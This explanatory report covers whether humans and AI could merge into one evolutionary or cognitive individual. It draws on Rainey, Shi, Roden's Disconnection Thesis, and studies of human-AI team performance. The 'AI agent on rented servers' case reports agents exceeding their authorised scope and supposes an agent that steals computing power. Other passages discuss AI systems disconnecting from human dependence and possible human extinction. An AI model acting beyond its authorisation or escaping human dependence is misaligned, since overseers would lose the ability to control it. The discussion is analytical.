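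Finally, he supposes that a law requires everybody to carry a device and pass on its contents. This copying rule has the same role as the reeds. Each person and device form a pair, and pairs vary and leave descendant pairs that resemble them in both person and device. If some pairs leave more descendants than others, selection acts on the pairs and favours those whose person and device work well together, so dependence deepens. At first, the person can do without the device, but the device cannot do without the person. After long enough, neither can do without the other, and the law is no longer necessary.

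Rainey accepts that hammers are similar to AI in some ways, since people have made them for a very long time, they affect survival, and parents hand them on. But he argues that people and AI can adapt to each other much faster, because AI can learn from a person and provoke a reaction immediately, while a hammer barely responds to its user. He also worries about who writes the copying rule, because a state or religious group could slip in algorithms that steer behaviour in its own interest, and every child would inherit them.

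Rainey calls such transitions "imminently realizable". That is true of the copying rule, which needs no new technology, but the rest would be slow. Thirty-five rounds of selection took the bacteria 70 days. At about 30 years per human generation, the same number of rounds would take more than a thousand years. The device half of a pair can change within a lifetime, but through learning and design rather than selection on pairs. A merger that arrives before machine superintelligence would have to rely on those faster processes.

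### One individual, two minds

Rainey and the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg extended the argument in a 2025 paper in the journal PNAS, which Shi (2026) discusses in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*. They compare the tightening links between humans and AI with earlier transitions, including the origin of chromosomes and of multicellular bodies. They ask whether cooperation, a division of labour and shared interests could eventually produce a new evolutionary individual.

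The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists possible early signs of a union between humans and AI. AI systems influence who finds a partner, a job or a place in education. Humans train AI, which then shapes human behaviour, and people increasingly rely on it for memory and decisions. In a possible future union, humans would supply energy and reproduction while AI served as the centre for information. Rainey and Hochberg call the idea speculative and think the outcome depends more on governments and institutions than on the technology.

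Hochberg says this would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because many great transitions involved a loss of autonomy and still led to more complex and stable forms of life. But that stability belonged to the whole, and Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, is more pessimistic about the parts. In the eukaryotic cell, the archaeon's side ended up with the nucleus and regulatory control, while the bacterium became the mitochondrion, an "energetic workhorse". Selection on a human-AI pair would not depend on which partner had made the other, so humans could end up in the mitochondrion's place.

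Shi, a language researcher at a college in Tianjin, does not dispute this, but argues that even if humans and AI became one evolutionary individual, they might not have one mind. Biologists identify an evolutionary individual by how it reproduces and how selection acts on it. A cognitive individual, in Shi's sense, keeps and revises a shared set of representations. He gives four signs of one: each part constrains what the other does with a memory, the memory outlasts the exchange, many kinds of thinking can draw on it, and both parts can correct it.

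Either kind of unity can exist without the other. A lichen is a partnership of a fungus and an alga, and some lichens disperse both partners together, but lichens aren't considered thinkers. Two old friends might rely on each other for half of what they remember without reproducing together. Selection on human-AI pairs would therefore not show that Otto and his notebook, or a user and her assistant, had become a single thinker.

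Shi also says what would count as evidence. A person's recollection would have to change the AI's record, and the AI's retrieval would have to measurably change what the person later recalls or infers. What they stored together would also have to carry over to planning, perception and emotion. On his account, no one has demonstrated this in full. A navigation app can be indispensable to a driver without being part of her mind.

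### Does AI affect how many children people have?

Animal breeders use a short equation that helps in testing Rainey's account:

R = h²S

S is how far the parents of the next generation differ from the population average, counting each parent once for every child. h² is the fraction of that difference the children inherit, and R is the change in the average in one generation. Suppose people and their assistants are scored on how well they work together. If the parents average 4 points above the population, and their children's pairs keep half of that advantage, the average rises by 2 points. Because the equation multiplies S by h², the average doesn't change if either is zero.

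S differs from zero only if some person-assistant pairs have more children than others *because* of how the two work together. It isn't enough for AI to influence reproduction in general. A dating app that everybody uses in the same way changes who meets whom, as railways did, without favouring one kind of pair.

For example, the economic theory paper *Artificial Intelligence Clones* (2025) models a platform that searches for partners by comparing AI representations of people. Suppose the platform has more data on one of two otherwise identical groups and so represents its members more accurately. A searcher is then matched with someone from that group more than half of the time, and almost always if people can differ in a large number of ways. If real dating platforms worked this way, people whom an AI could represent well would have an advantage in finding partners. But this result comes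 from a model, and an advantage in finding partners may not lead to having more children.

Neuroscience News describes a review in which the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks suggests that AI could influence the evolution of attention spans, personality and even brain size. But he concludes that its overall effect on who has more children is likely to be small compared with its immediate effects on culture and people's lives.

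S could also be negative. PsyPost's *Smaller brains, fewer friends* discusses "virtual friends", which users treat as if they had feelings, though they have none, and suggests that our descendants might feel less lonely without human company. If the people most attached to their assistants have the fewest children, selection would work against the human-machine pair and favour people who have little interest in the machines. Rainey's account requires that attachment to AI help people leave descendants, which nobody has yet shown.

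### Can a child inherit an assistant?

The other term, h², depends on whether children's assistants resemble their parents' assistants. Commercial AI fits the theory poorly here because companies replace their models within months, sometimes without asking the user. Even at one replacement a year, a child born today would have seen thirty models replaced by the age of thirty, when many people become parents.

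Every user of a given model also gets the same replacement. Rainey himself says that people and the microbes in their bodies would evolve as a unit if mothers passed the microbes on at birth and none arrived from elsewhere afterwards. A software update does arrive from elsewhere, bringing in what the company learned from millions of strangers and making the assistants of different families more alike.

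Personal data might survive these changes. An assistant's saved record of its user, such as her preferences, past conversations and habits, can in principle move from one model to the next, and a parent could leave it to a child. This is close to what Rainey means by the contents of a device. But the record would have to keep influencing behaviour through many replacements of the software that reads it, and a teenager would have to want an assistant tailored to her mother, when she might well prefer to delete the record. If either condition fails, most of the device's contribution to h² disappears, leaving ordinary human heredity and upbringing.

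By 2026, Rainey had partly conceded the point. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* distinguishes three routes to a human-AI individual. In one, persistent AI infrastructure changes the conditions of human evolution but has no offspring. He says today's large language models broadly fit this description. They improve through retraining, and each version passes what it has acquired to the next, which he compares to Lamarckian inheritance. Because the human-AI pair does not reproduce, such systems stay largely outside Darwinian individuality. Another route would require AI lineages to copy themselves, vary and compete before they partner with humans. The third is his 2023 proposal, in which children inherit AI as part of their development.

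He considers that last route the clearest candidate for what he calls an autogenic transition, in which a lineage produces its new partner from within itself. The eukaryotic cell formed when two independent lineages joined, whereas people made AI. Transmissible cancers show that a lineage can produce a new evolving population. In dogs, Tasmanian devils and some shellfish, tumour cells have escaped their original host and spread from animal to animal for many generations. But these cells are parasites, so they don't show that a lineage produced this way will cooperate. The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) states explicitly that the paper does not predict a human-AI transition. The paper sets out how to recognise one.

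### Families or firms?

Businesses, which Rainey's 2026 paper also considers, may be a better place to look than the family. Firms vary and compete, but they do not ordinarily leave offspring that resemble them. AI could change that if a company stores its routines, training and ways of making decisions in software. It could then copy the software to a new site, hire new people and open a descendant that works much like the original. Competition would favour business-AI combinations that copy themselves reliably. Schönfeldt's *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations* also explores human-AI organisations that replicate.

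A franchise restaurant already does some of this with a printed manual. AI could make the copy more exact and keep correcting staff who depart from it. Firms also don't have to wait for human generations, since a new branch can open in a few months. Both points make selection among firms more plausible than selection among families with phones.

But the human half of the combination is now a firm's workers, who are recruited and whose children do not belong to its next branch. Rainey expects such firms to select, train and keep people according to how well they comply with the AI's routines. This would not affect anyone's genes, and a worker who dislikes it can resign, whereas a mitochondrion cannot leave its cell. The firm and its software evolve as a unit, while individual workers come and go.

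The bacterium and the archaeon merged because each could succeed only if the other did. A company that sells an AI assistant depends on how many users pay, not on the survival of any particular family or customer. It gains from subscribers who have no children, and it can supply two rival firms at once. As long as one provider serves millions of people, the interests of a user and her assistant remain only loosely aligned.

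Other biologists have proposed larger units. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, the introduction to the journal issue that contained Rainey's 2023 paper, describes a proposal in which the new individual is a closed group of people and its culture. This "sociont" would have emerged at least half a million years ago. Bownds (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, reads Rainey and Hochberg as describing a future competition between cultures that have absorbed different AI systems. Rainey's earlier paper gives a reason to doubt that societies can be such units. One society can replace another, as grey squirrels have replaced red ones in parts of Britain, but societies don't produce daughter societies as beehives produce new hives. The choice of unit matters because a winning firm or culture could be one in which most people are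 worse off.

### From occasional tool to inseparable unit

The table below is this report's own synthesis. Its second, third and fifth stages come from Shi's five levels of integration, and its last two come from Rainey's argument. Each stage has a marker that an outside observer could check.

| Stage | Observable marker | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Occasional tool | The user does the task as well as ever when the device is missing | Ordinary |
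| Regular support | The user does better with the device but still sets the goal and judges the result | Common, according to Shi |
| Two-way routine | Over months, each side's next step regularly depends on what the other did | Emerging, according to Shi |
| Dependence | Without the device, the user does worse than before she adopted it | Early signs, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology |
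| Shared thinking | Person and device maintain a common record of events that both revise and use in many kinds of task | Not established, according to Shi |
| Device in the body | Only surgery can remove it | Routine for hearing and heart rhythm, but not for raising intelligence above the normal range |
| Inherited pairing | Children's assistants resemble their parents' more than other people's, even after updates | Handed-down phones and subscriptions at most |
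| Inseparable unit | Person and device leave descendants only as a pair | No known case |

The rows run roughly from loose to tight joining, but the stages need not occur in that order. A person with a pacemaker, for example, has a device in her body but almost no two-way routine with it. In Rainey's scheme, inheritance comes before dependence, because the copying rule allows selection to make the partners need each other. Shi says his own levels are not an inevitable sequence, and that a system can be high on one dimension and low on another. Each row also has a different cause. Convenience can bring about a routine, but a device in the body needs surgeons and regulators, and an inherited pairing needs parents or a law.

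We cannot predict the order of the stages from past dependence on technology either, because people have always needed tools but have abandoned nearly every particular one. In *Becoming human in the age of AI*, Högberg (2026) calls people "obligatory tool users", who cannot survive without some kind of technology, and points to stone tools about 3.3 million years old. Yet he thinks the future path of humans and AI is unpredictable.

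That is also why most of the stages are reversible. A user can cancel a subscription and, with practice, recover a skill. A company can withdraw a model overnight, and a government can ban one. People can even lose the use of a device in the body. Second Sight, an American company, stopped supporting its retinal implants around 2020, and patients whose implants failed lost their artificial vision because nobody could repair the devices, although the electronics were still in their eyes.

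Only the last stage resists reversal by definition, since neither partner can reproduce alone, and even there biology has an exception. In 2016, researchers reported that *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism from the gut of a chinchilla, has no mitochondria at all. Its ancestors lost theirs after picking up bacterial genes that could do the one job they still needed mitochondria for. If humans ever occupied the mitochondrion's place, the partner in control could likewise drop them once it had a substitute, and the merger would end in disconnection.

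## When would a machine or an altered human stop being part of the human world?

A partner that outgrew its need for humans and dropped them would be an example of what David Roden calls disconnection. *The Disconnection Thesis* (Roden, 2013) sets out when something that began among humans has stopped being human, without first defining what a human being essentially is. On this account, a thing has left the human world if it can keep going and make more of its kind without depending on the network of people and technology that produced it.

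A slow technical process could be enough to cause disconnection, without a singularity or a machine that improves itself or is cleverer than people. Natural selection has already produced one very unusual form of life, humans, and Roden sees nothing special about the present that would rule out another.

### Why a toothbrush is a "wide human"

Roden uses "human" in two senses. Narrow humans are members of the species *Homo sapiens*. The Wide Human is the planet-wide network of those people and their tools, languages, laws and cities. An individual thing is a wide human as long as it depends on this network to keep functioning and contributes something to it. This includes people, as well as phones, toothbrushes and farm animals. A toothbrush, for example, does nothing unless someone holds it, and it contributes by cleaning teeth.

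Cities and financial markets depend on people much as an animal depends on its organs, and people depend on their tools and languages. Like Lenoir, Roden draws on Deacon's account of how symbols shaped human brains.

Roden also defines descent broadly, because posthumans might not be anybody's biological children. Something is a wide descendant of humans if it results from a technical process that began with any part of the Wide Human, or with an earlier wide descendant. Suppose engineers build an AI system, and ten generations later one of its successors designs a robot. The robot is a wide descendant of humans even though no person worked on it.

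With these terms in place, Roden says that a wide descendant of humans is posthuman if and only if one of two things is true:

- Technical alteration has caused it to stop belonging to the Wide Human.
- It is a wide descendant of a being that left in this way.

The clause about descendants covers beings that start life outside. They never stopped belonging to the Wide Human, because they never belonged to it.

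Roden's definition doesn't depend on intelligence. A machine that could outthink every living physicist would still be a wide human, as a toothbrush is, if it needed people to run the power station and replace its failed chips, and did some work for them. Machine superintelligence could therefore arrive without any disconnection. The definition also doesn't separate humans from machines, since wide humans include both, and both altered people and machines could disconnect.

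Taken literally, the definition would oddly count a phone in a landfill as posthuman, because the phone no longer contributes to anything. Roden (2018), in *Disconnection at the Limit*, therefore restricts disconnection to agents, which he defines very undemandingly as systems that maintain themselves. An agent has more or less "functional autonomy" depending on how well it can use its surroundings to survive. Arthritis lowers a person's functional autonomy, and learning a new skill raises it.

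This deals with the phone but leaves some stranger cases. A pet pig is one of Roden's examples of a wide human. If it escapes and founds a herd in the forest, it has left the network and reproduced outside it, but it isn't posthuman, because technology didn't give it the ability to do so. A bacterium that escaped from a laboratory and thrived in the soil *because* of genes technicians had added seems to meet every condition. Roden says he is interested in powerful agents, so he could reply that a bacterium has too little autonomy to matter, but he would then have to say how much autonomy is enough.

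### Why not define posthumans by their abilities or their children?

In the more familiar definition by the transhumanist philosopher Nick Bostrom, as Roden quotes it, a posthuman has at least one "posthuman capacity". This is a central capacity that greatly exceeds what any current human could reach without new technology. The capacities Bostrom considers are healthy lifespan, thinking and emotional life. On this definition, a woman who stayed fit until she was 300 would be posthuman even if she worked in ordinary jobs all her life. Roden would call her human, because she would still depend on the same employers, doctors and transport as everyone else.

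Roden objects that Bostrom's definition assumes posthumans would have more of what we already value. John Danaher notes in a 2015 piece for IEET, a technology ethics institute, that transhumanists tend to prize the same abilities as humanists, such as reason and autonomy. But a posthuman might lose one of these abilities and gain another that we have no name for. Roden's example is the Borg in *Star Trek*, a collective with formidable technology whose individual members can no longer reflect or decide for themselves. The Borg are hard to place above or below humans on Bostrom's scale, but they have plainly left human society.

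A definition by capacities also needs a threshold. In *Wrestling with the Posthuman*, Malík (2022) notes that many transhumanists treat radical enhancement as continuous with ordinary medicine, and he asks why, in that case, aspirin hasn't already made us posthuman. He adds that improving a horse normally produces a better horse, not a car. Roden avoids this problem by speaking of "alteration" instead of enhancement. His own boundary is also imprecise, since a thing can be more or less dependent, but an observer could at least check what it depends on.

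The philosopher Nicholas Agar looks to biology instead. Biologists often follow Ernst Mayr in treating a species as a population whose members can breed with one another but not with outsiders. Agar proposes that posthumans would appear if, and only if, radical enhancement created a reproductive barrier between enhanced people and the rest. Roden likes the general approach because it treats a species as a particular population with a history, rather than a group defined by a shared essence. But he thinks a reproductive barrier is the wrong test. Laboratories can already move genes between species that never mate, and Mayr's concept doesn't apply to anything that reproduces without sex, which would include every AI system. A barrier might also matter less than it sounds, since two groups that couldn't have children together could still share a currency and a parliament.

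Roden's account contrasts more sharply with critical posthumanism. Hayles's reader at the computer terminal, who has supposedly become posthuman already, is an ordinary wide human on Roden's definition. Malík says that for critical posthumanists, a person can become posthuman by changing their attitude to the human. Roden's definition requires a material change, such as no longer depending on human systems for power.

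### Five cases

A pacemaker opens the boundary between its wearer's body and machines, but it also makes her depend on cardiologists, a manufacturer and a surgeon who replaces the device when its battery runs down. By Roden's test, she is further from disconnection than a hunter-gatherer with a flint knife, and each additional implant that needs servicing would increase that distance.

**A person whose implant replaces language-like thought** resembles the people in an example of Roden's, who use technology to share a rich but wordless kind of thought. Much of human thinking consists of attitudes to statements, such as believing that snow is white or wanting a candidate to win. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that only users of a shared language can have beliefs, because believing something requires understanding that one might be mistaken, and people learn this by comparing their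 judgements with other people's. If the people in Roden's example stopped needing language, they might lose beliefs in the ordinary sense and become unable to take part in our society. Roden says they would then "bud off" like a new species. He thinks this could take many lifetimes and might never be complete, because some of them might still be able to talk to us a little.

But someone who cannot join in may still be unable to manage alone. One woman with such an implant could not sign a lease or explain her symptoms, but she would still need food, housing and someone to repair the device, so she would remain a wide human, though a very isolated one. Only a community that fed itself, maintained its own implants and fitted them to its children would satisfy the definition.

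**An AI agent on rented servers** can disobey its developers without disconnecting from the human world. In 2026, some AI agents acted outside the scope their developers had authorised, but they still relied on computers and electricity that people supplied. Roden gave this kind of dependence in 2013 as his reason for saying that the AI of the time had not disconnected. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) similarly observes that current AI runs on hardware that doesn't maintain itself as living things do, though it uses the point to argue that such systems are not conscious subjects. In his 2018 paper, Roden also makes it a condition that posthumans be able to acquire purposes humans did not set, but an agent that breaks rules to finish an assigned task may not have a new purpose.

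The case also exposes a gap in Roden's definition, which requires a wide human both to depend on the network and to contribute to it. An agent that earned money online and paid for its own computing power would do both. An agent that stole its computing power and gave nothing back would depend on the network without contributing. It would no longer be a wide human, even though anyone who found its power supply could switch it off. Roden is unlikely to have intended this result. Elsewhere he says that a posthuman goes "feral" by becoming able to function and replicate independently, and it makes more sense to use that ability as the test.

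A factory that gathers its own raw materials, generates its own power, repairs its machines and builds more factories could carry on without people, even if its control software were quite stupid. Under the 2013 definition, it would already have disconnected because it no longer depends on the human network, even if it still shipped refrigerators to its owner. Under the 2018 wording, a posthuman "now acts outside" the Wide Human, so the factory would count only once it stopped serving people. The two versions also differ on the robots it builds. If the factory built a robot and sold it to a family, the robot would be posthuman by descent under the 2013 definition, even if it did housework for them all its life.

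No one is close to building a factory that can copy itself. A modern chip plant relies on specialist suppliers in many countries, so a self-copying factory would have to reproduce a large part of the industrial economy.

An uploaded mind, a working copy of a person's brain in a computer, has no human body. But if she remembers her childhood, argues with her sister and pays a data centre to keep her running, she is a wide human. If the same mind were moved to a spacecraft that could repair and duplicate itself, she would become posthuman without any change in her thoughts or feelings. Roden accepts this consequence. Disconnection is a relation to the human network, and we can't infer from it alone what the disconnected being is like.

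### Does entanglement delay a break or prepare one?

On Roden's account, entanglement and disconnection are opposites at any given moment. A machine that needs people to mine its metals, make its chips and repair its cooling system can't leave the human world. It might be dangerous, but it would have to keep some people alive and working, or replace them first. As long as machines need us in many ways, more entanglement should delay disconnection.

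That protection comes only from the machines' dependence on people. Our dependence on machines doesn't restrain them, and it can grow while their dependence on us shrinks. Suppose an electricity company lets software balance the grid, then has robots inspect the lines and eventually replace the transformers. At each step the staff rely more on the machines, so people and technology would seem to have grown closer. But each step also removes a job for which the machines needed a person. If companies did the same in mining, transport and chip making, they would have unintentionally assembled most of a self-sufficient system. People would then be in the worst position, because they would still depend on machines that could operate without them.

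Roden describes biological humans as "currently" obligatory parts of technical systems, which implies that this could change. Whether entanglement with people keeps a machine in the human world depends on how many of its needs only people can meet. Counting how often people use machines would not measure this dependence.

A closer merger with machines wouldn't by itself make humans posthuman either. If Rainey's human-AI pairs ever became new evolutionary individuals, they would still belong to the Wide Human for as long as they needed its hospitals and power stations. A colony of pairs that could do without these would be posthuman. Merger, machine superintelligence and disconnection are separate developments, and any of them could come first.

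The blogger Rick Searle doubts that we should be watching for a break from the human world. *The King of Weird Futures*, his review of Roden's book, compares disconnection to the isolation of animals on an island, which can quickly make them different from their relatives on the mainland. But modern technology develops all over the world at once, and new techniques soon spread. Searle therefore expects the most radical change to arise inside the Wide Human, where an invention has the resources of a whole civilisation behind it, rather than in a separate enclave, even one far out in space.

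This seems right about where power lies. A machine that ran every government and bank on earth would not count as posthuman under Roden's definition if it still needed human electricians. Roden could fairly answer that he is defining "posthuman", not ranking changes by size. But someone who used his thesis as a warning system would look for machines leaving the human world and miss the largest change, which would be happening inside it.

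### Can anyone see a disconnection coming?

Roden thinks nobody could predict a disconnection before it happens. He borrows the idea of "diachronic emergence" from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, for a result of a process over time that nobody could work out from the starting point without letting the process run. Disconnection could come from technologies that have almost nothing in common, and Roden holds that only a working model can prove an untried technology feasible. For example, physicists know that controlled fusion would break no laws of nature, but that doesn't guarantee a practical reactor. By the time somebody has a prototype that could cause a disconnection, the process may have begun.

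This ignorance would end with the first disconnection, because people could then recognise the conditions that produced it and predict others like it. Here Roden differs from Herbrechter, for whom the future is unknowable by definition and retreats like a horizon as we approach. Roden also sees no reason why posthumans must remain permanently beyond our understanding. Some might think in both their format and ours and act as interpreters, and scholars could then take up "Posthuman Studies" as a subject.

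By 2018 Roden was less confident that people would recognise even the first disconnection. He imagines a "hyperplastic" agent, which can change its own structure in as fine detail as it likes without losing the ability to change it again. If minds depend on physical states but nobody can read beliefs off those states, such an agent could never tell which of its beliefs would survive its next alteration. It would have no use for the idea of belief, and we might not recognise it as an agent. Roden admits that such an agent may be impossible in a world like ours, but he concludes that his thesis provides no criteria for telling when a disconnection has occurred.

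Roden's arguments work better for some questions than for others. It may well be impossible to know in advance what being a posthuman would be like or what one would want. But engineers can investigate whether machines are coming to depend on people less, for example by finding out which repairs still need a human and how long a data centre would run without staff. Forecasters could be wrong about the date and still see machines becoming more independent. His point about prototypes shows only that nobody can be certain a technology will work, and people routinely prepare for things that are likely but not certain.

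### An interest in making posthumans

Unpredictability leads Roden to an ethical problem he calls the posthuman impasse. People ought to consider the results of the technology they create, and posthumans might be the most important result, so refusing to judge them is irresponsible. But trying may be hopeless, because posthumans might be so unlike us that we couldn't judge their lives. Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* has an economy in which software trades too fast for any conscious person to follow and grinds up inhabited planets for material. Stross can make this future dreadful because he invented it. Faced with real posthumans, Roden says, we couldn't assume that a world with them and without us was worse than a world with us and without them.

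Roden's solution is to wait for the evidence and help produce it. He argues that we could evaluate posthumans after a disconnection, so if we have an interest in evaluating them, we also have one in making or becoming them. In *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis*, a 2011 summary of the argument, he went further and said that becoming posthuman was better than watching, because those who changed themselves could help shape posthuman life.

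The precautionary objection is that people who want to do something that might cause enormous harm should first have to show that it won't. Roden himself says that a disconnection could lead to the rapid extinction of all humans. If its effects can't be known beforehand, nobody can show that it is safe.

Roden replies that the strictest precautionary principle, which forbids any technology with uncertain long-term effects, would forbid almost everything, including a decision to give technology up. A reasonable version would require some evidence of danger, but that evidence will appear only when a disconnection is nearly possible. Nobody in the nineteenth century could have foreseen the computer industry from the logic of George Boole and Gottlob Frege, and Roden thinks we are no better able to predict where today's ideas will lead. Even a cautious society therefore has to develop technologies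 far enough to recognise which ones are dangerous. He concludes that trying to create posthumans is compatible with reasonable caution.

The last step doesn't follow, because the argument justifies, at most, research up to the point where people can see that a disconnection is possible. A society could reach that point and stop. An interest in knowing something also isn't always a reason to find out by experiment, as with whether a mushroom is poisonous, and the evidence is worth little if nobody survives to use it. In 2011 Roden argued that precaution makes sense only when we know the worst case, and that we can't know it here. But we don't need to understand posthuman experience to know that everyone's death would be very bad for us.

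The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews assessment of *Posthuman Life*, Roden's 2014 book developing the thesis at length, is more sympathetic. The reviewer agrees that people will probably identify dangerous technologies too late. Precaution requires somebody to be in control of technology, but Roden describes techniques that multiply one another across fields with no one directing the whole. This is a fair argument against a ban, but it counts equally against his own proposal. If people can't steer technology well enough to avoid making posthumans, they can't steer it well enough to make good ones either.

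The reviewer also wanted more on the difference between agents and moral agents. A self-maintaining system might pursue its ends very effectively without being able to care about anyone else's. If posthumans were like that, disconnection could end morality as we know it, and the reviewer is somewhat surprised that the book finishes so optimistically. Roden answers in the book that an apparent moral danger on our side of a disconnection could be a chance to explore valuable ways of living that we don't yet know about.

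Searle finds little guidance in the book on regulating technologies that could wipe people out, and points out that their extinction would probably prevent any posthuman future too. He accepts that humans have no fixed essence, but denies that this leaves us free to create whatever we like. Just as a parent can use what a hard childhood taught her, people could insist that any posthumans they make suffer less than they do. He worries that posthumans will instead come from wherever the most money goes, which is now military and corporate competition.

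In 2018 Roden raised a further problem with making a public decision about whether to create posthumans. A vote requires a settled list of voters, but the technology could change who is able to take part and what they care about. People who had already altered themselves might vote quite differently from those who hadn't, and Roden sees no neutral way to decide beforehand whose votes should count.

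## Do people and AI systems already work as one mind?

Roden's problem about whose votes should count assumes that we can tell one thinker from another. That may already be getting harder for people who spend the working day with an AI assistant. Högberg expects thinking to become "seamlessly distributed across humans and AI" and predicts that the two together will do things neither could do alone. His essay is theoretical, but other researchers have studied people working with AI in hundreds of experiments, many of which are relevant to his prediction.

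If a person and an AI system did think as one, we would expect three things:

- The pair outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone.
- The person does worse after losing the AI than she would have done if she had never used it.
- The AI is as available to her, and as trusted, as the notebook is to Otto in Clark and Chalmers's extended-mind argument.

Passing one of these tests is only weak evidence of a shared mind. A good doubles pair at tennis beats either player alone but is still two people. Someone who drives everywhere may become too unfit to walk five miles, but nobody thinks her car is part of her.

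### Do pairs beat the better partner?

The usual starting point is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. It distinguishes "augmentation", in which the pair does better than the person alone, from "synergy", in which the pair does better than either one alone.

Human-AI pairs outperformed people alone by a Hedges' g of 0.64 but fell short of the better of the two partners working alone by 0.23. Hedges' g is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. If unaided people average 60 points with a standard deviation of 10, a g of 0.5 puts the pairs at 65.

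That average combines two opposite results, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports separately. Working together produced a gain of 0.46 over the person alone when the person was better at the task, but a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone when the AI was better. Most of these experiments used older systems that sorted or labelled things, so the results might not apply well to chatbots.

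In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their analysis for generative AI, pooling 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier set. People working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. But the pairs did worse than the better of the two partners working alone, by 0.35 standard deviations.

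The shortfall rests on much less evidence than the gain, because only 54 experiments also tested the AI alone. Removing eight outlying experiments shrinks the shortfall to 0.20. Peer review takes time, so many of the studies probably used models that their makers have since replaced. Still, two nearly separate bodies of research on different kinds of AI have found the same pattern.

Adding a competent person to a good AI system can make it worse. Suppose an AI answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a person answers 80% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 26 questions in every 100, and the AI will be right on 18 of those. If the person settles each disagreement by tossing a coin, the pair will score 85%, compared with 90% for the AI alone. To improve on the AI, the person has to pick the right answer in more than 18 of the 26 disagreements. Picking the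 right answer in all 26 would give the pair a score of 98%.

In principle, then, people can gain a lot from working with AI, but only if they know when to overrule it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites research in which people discounted AI advice that was correct. It is also optimistic to assume that the person and the AI make unrelated mistakes. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that a scientist and an AI system may rely on the same literature and conventional assumptions, in which case the second opinion adds little.

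People can learn when to overrule an AI, but most experiments don't give them the chance. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses the 2024 data and finds somewhat better results where participants found out afterwards whether they had been right. AI explanations were associated with synergy when participants also got this feedback, and with losses when they didn't. A plausible reason is that fluent explanations persuade people even when they are wrong.

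Some people and AI systems perform better together than either does without the other. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), participants managed stock with help from a conventional ordering algorithm. When a language model also advised them, they averaged 0.534 on the study's scale. This was about 10% higher than the 0.484 averaged by the better of the two alternatives, people with the algorithm or the model with the algorithm. The gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but the experiment covered only three demand scenarios.

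*AutoAnalysis* also reports better results when people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different subtasks. That finding is exploratory, but it fits poorly with the idea of a shared mind, because it suggests that the pairs that came closest to synergy were often those in which it was clearer who did what.

### What happened to chess teams?

Vinge suggested that teams of humans and computers should play chess, and people tried this for years. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, where each man could consult a computer. The match ended 3–3. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, so the machines seem to have cancelled most of his advantage.

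In 2005 an online "freestyle" chess tournament allowed any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs running three ordinary computers won, beating grandmasters who also had machines. Kasparov concluded that a good method for working with computers mattered more than strength at chess. Kelly reported in *Wired* in 2014 that mixed teams had won 53 games in a freestyle event that year, while engines playing alone had won 42.

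Chess engines then kept improving. By the end of 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero had learned to play far beyond human level from the rules alone. Freestyle events have largely died out. Correspondence chess is the closest thing to a continuing test, since its international federation lets players use engines. Nearly all games between its strongest players are now draws. These players still choose openings, compare engines and decide how to use computing time, but their choices rarely win a game.

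A high rate of draws doesn't prove that the person adds nothing. Chess is probably a draw with perfect play, and if so, at some point no partner can improve the result. Medicine and software have no such ceiling. But chess does show that a mixed team's advantage can last a decade or two and then fade without the people getting worse.

### Twice as much code

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) offers a test outside the laboratory. It followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told his engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. His measure was the number of merged pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that a colleague normally checks before they take effect.

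At the company studied, monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Developers don't seem to be padding their numbers, because the typical change got larger, and working more days explains at most a fifth of the increase. It is less certain how much of the increase AI caused, because developers chose when to adopt the tools and other things at the company changed in the same months. The researchers' preferred estimate of AI's effect is a 46% rise, but two stricter methods give much smaller figures that could be due to chance.

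Checking the code became the difficult part. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to read. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with at least one written comment from a human fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before, so there was no visible collapse in quality, but He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects. Their study also didn't test AI working without developers, so it can show augmentation but not synergy.

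There is some evidence that people understand code less well when a language model generates it. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), an experiment with at most 35 participants, found that language models sped up programming but slowed later work such as finding bugs. The developers generally knew that they understood the generated code less well. This would be surprising if the person and the model were a single author, since authors can normally explain what they meant.

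### Do doctors lose skill when AI helps them?

Almost everyone does worse after losing a useful tool, so the removal test needs a stricter comparison, either with the person's performance before they adopted the tool or with similar people who never had it.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the video as the doctor works. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that had begun using such a system. They looked only at procedures that 19 experienced doctors did without AI, in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after.

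A fall of six percentage points could matter a great deal to patients. But nobody assigned doctors or patients at random, and the two periods were short. A change in season or in the kind of patient might explain part of the difference.

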